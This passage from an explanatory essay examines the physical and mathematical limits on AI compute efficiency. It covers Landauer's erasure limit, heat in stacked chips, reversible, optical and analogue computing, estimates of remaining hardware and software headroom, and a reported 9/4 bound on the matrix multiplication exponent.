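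The estimate understates the energy that memory uses because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each and run on a phone, has to read 28 billion bits for each token, which takes 0.14 joules. If the phone can shed 4 watts of heat, it can produce at most 29 tokens a second, even if the arithmetic takes no energy.

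### The cost of erasing a bit

Beyond the limits of CMOS, there is a limit that applies to any machine that erases information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, described it in 1961. It follows from four steps, whose physics Frank (2002), in *Physical Limits of Computing*, explains:

1. Before erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. Two possible states have become one.
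2. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of the whole world can't turn into the same state. The lost difference has to survive outside the bit, which doubles the number of possible states of the surroundings.
3. Entropy is k × ln(number of possible states), where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Doubling the number of states adds k ln 2, or 9.57 × 10^−24 joules per kelvin.
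4. Adding entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes T joules of heat per unit of entropy. Erasing one bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

The limit also resolves a puzzle posed by James Clerk Maxwell. In his thought experiment, a tiny demon measures the molecules of a gas and uses the measurements to turn the gas's heat into useful work, apparently without expending any energy. Charles Bennett of IBM pointed out that the demon has to store the measurements. Its memory eventually fills up, and clearing it takes at least as much energy as the demon gained.

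An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for each 16-bit operation, 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This doesn't mean that chips could become 250 million times more efficient, because an operation involves far more than one erasure. Even a minimal 4-bit multiplication switches about 30 transistors, and each switch needs a wire.

A switch also has to be reliable. Heat makes particles jump over an energy barrier E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2, the probability is one half, and the stored bit is useless. An H100 makes about 10^19 switches a second, so keeping errors below one a second requires barriers of about 44 kT, more than 60 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for CMOS, which allows for all of this, is still about a million times the energy of one erasure.

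Cooling a chip lowers its Landauer limit, but the refrigerator also uses energy. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that takes an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip at −269°C (about 4 kelvin). The limit at that temperature is 75 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to 300, which cancels the entire reduction. Real refrigerators need several times more. A superconducting chip can still save energy overall if it dissipates much less than a CMOS chip before cooling is counted, but the refrigerator it needs won't fit in a phone.

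### Estimates of the total room

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better chips could raise effective compute by about 2 orders of magnitude (about 7 doublings) within present technology and about 6 (about 20 doublings) in total. Better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude (about 40 doublings). Forethought calls the work a rough research note.

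The first estimate is Ho and colleagues' figure of 200-fold. Forethought's second estimate starts with Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, so the gap is 6.5 orders of magnitude.

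This calculation assumes that each erasure uses exactly the Landauer minimum energy and that wires use none. Requiring reliable switches reduces the gap to less than five orders of magnitude. The 2025 figure also seems to be for 4-bit numbers, because the B200 reaches 10^13 operations per joule only at 4 bits. That makes the gap look slightly smaller than it is, but this error is minor compared with those from the first two assumptions.

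The software estimate is much weaker. It has three steps:

1. A person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning.
2. If GPT-6 was as much bigger than GPT-4 as GPT-4 was than GPT-2, its training would take 10^29 FLOP. If each of those operations was as useful as one in the brain, the brain would be five orders of magnitude more efficient.
3. The brain isn't the limit either. People spend little of their time on focused study, evolution searched blindly, and neurons have to work within biological constraints. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

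The second step is already out of date. The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 1/200 of what Forethought projected for GPT-6. If GPT-6 used no more than that, the gap between its training compute and the brain's is 2.7 orders of magnitude, and the midpoint of the estimate for software falls to just under 10 orders of magnitude.

The first step is uncertain too. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power covers four orders of magnitude, and that uncertainty carries over to the estimate for a lifetime of learning. That estimate also leaves out whatever computation it took for evolution to shape the brain a newborn inherits. The third step is the least certain, because nobody has built a learner 10,000 times more efficient than a brain, let alone ten billion times.

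Still, software probably has much more room to improve than CMOS chips do. Improving by ten orders of magnitude would take about 21 years if algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, and 10 years if they improved 10-fold. But the estimate is for the compute needed for training, so it is of little help in judging how much memory a finished model needs on a phone.

### Stacking and heat

Koomey thinks there is still room to improve software and make switches smaller, but that using it will take changes in technology, organisation and business models. One such change is stacking transistors, which gives IBM's June prototype nearly twice the density of the company's 2021 prototype. IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency. It also reports a 40% improvement in the scaling of on-chip memory cells, which matters because ordinary cells have almost stopped shrinking.

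So far IBM has demonstrated working inverters, the simplest logic circuits, which turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. It expects production in five years at the earliest. In October, IBM (2026) announced joint research with Siemens on the software needed to design and manufacture such chips.

But heat still has to leave through the chip's surface. With twice as many transistors in the same area and 1.7 times as many operations per joule, a chip running at the same speed produces about 18% more heat per square millimetre. An H100 already sheds nearly one watt per square millimetre, so a stack of ten such layers running at full speed would have to shed nearly nine watts through the same area.

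Designers can avoid this by running the layers slowly at a lower voltage. Halving the voltage reduces the energy of each switch to a quarter. Ten layers at half the voltage and 40% of the clock speed would draw as much power as one ordinary layer and do four times the work. But they would use ten times as much processed silicon, so each operation would cost more unless layers became much cheaper to make. Stacking also makes it harder to connect a chip to the outside, because the number of links grows with the chip's edge or surface, while the number of transistors grows with the stack's volume.

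In 2014 Markov cited a forecast that heat would soon force chips to keep 99% of their circuits switched off. AI chips have done much better than that, reaching about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed in the tests described earlier, although their circuits for other number formats were idle during those tests.

### Other kinds of machine

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it can use less energy than the limit allows. It also has to avoid wasting the energy stored in its circuits. Suddenly charging a wire of capacitance C to voltage V wastes ½CV². If the charging takes a time t much longer than the circuit's delay RC, where R is its resistance, the loss is only about CV² × RC/t, so taking twice as long halves it.

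The drawback is therefore speed, because a chip that runs at a tenth of its normal speed needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. At Ho and colleagues' prices, an H100 costs ten times as much as its electricity, so slowing it down tenfold would make each operation about nine times as expensive, even if the electricity were free. Reversible chips will make economic sense only if hardware becomes much cheaper relative to energy. They also need extra circuits to keep intermediate results, and slow circuits lose more energy to leakage during each operation. Markov reports that superconducting circuits have computed reversibly with less energy than Landauer's limit, but that they apparently can't be scaled up.

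Optical devices send signals as light instead of charging a wire, which saves the most energy over long distances. Light is less useful inside an arithmetic circuit, because its wavelength is many times the width of a transistor and converting signals to and from electricity takes energy. Optical links between chips are more realistic than optical processors, and they would help bandwidth grow faster.

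An analogue chip represents a number by a physical quantity, such as a voltage. It can multiply by passing a current through a resistor and add by joining two wires, so it needs far fewer transistors than a digital circuit. But noise builds up with each step, and every extra bit of precision requires halving the noise. Markov lists scale, reliability and long error-free calculations as the unsolved problems of analogue computing. Neural networks can work with 4-bit numbers, so they suit such chips better than most programs do. However, a chip that converts its results to digital form after every layer loses part of the saving.

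The ultimate limits are much farther away. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, puts current technology roughly 35 orders of magnitude below the theoretical maximum speed. Closing that gap would take about 230 years at one doubling every two years. Jacob Bekenstein's limit on how much information a region of space can hold is also irrelevant to today's engineers. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) is right that physics leaves plenty of room, but no known design could use most of it.

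### Floors under algorithms

Mathematics also limits efficiency, because some problems need a minimum number of steps whatever the method. The most relevant recent result concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that when each matrix is divided into four blocks, the product can be computed with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this within each block, at every level, reduces the total to about n^2.81, where the exponent is log2(7). Over the next five decades researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected its true value to be 2.

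OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026. Several researchers then proved the result in other ways, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gave an explicit method. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave another. Pass's method encodes many multiplications of polynomials so that c of them produce c + 2 results, at the price of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating the trick gives any exponent above

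1.5 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is 2.367, barely better than the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows.

In November OpenAI published a proof that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof. If a faster method existed, one could use it to repeatedly compress a type of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist.

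The proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 uses matrices that are 8,192 numbers wide. At that size the ordinary method takes 5.5 × 10^11 multiplications and the lower bound is 3.2 × 10^8, so no method could reduce the count by more than about 1,700-fold. An older lower bound of roughly 2.5n² had already ruled out reductions above about 3,300-fold. For AI, the new proof therefore lowers the maximum possible gain by only about one doubling.

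The new method doesn't help at the sizes AI uses. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning its constants are enormous. If a method takes K × n^2.25 operations, it beats the ordinary n^3 method only when n^0.75 is greater than K. For n = 8,192, K would have to be less than about 860. Strassen's method is usable at this size, but each application saves only an eighth of the multiplications and requires more additions and memory traffic, so the practical gain is small.

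Even a perfect method of multiplying matrices would make little difference on a phone. When a model generates text for one user, it multiplies each matrix by a single column of numbers. It has to use every parameter once, so the ordinary method is already close to the minimum number of operations.

A developer can avoid the floor by changing the calculation, as mixture of experts does. The theorem covers exact products of arbitrary matrices, and a neural network doesn't have to compute any particular product. Mathematicians have no comparable theorem for the minimum compute needed to learn a skill, so nobody knows how close today's training methods are to it.
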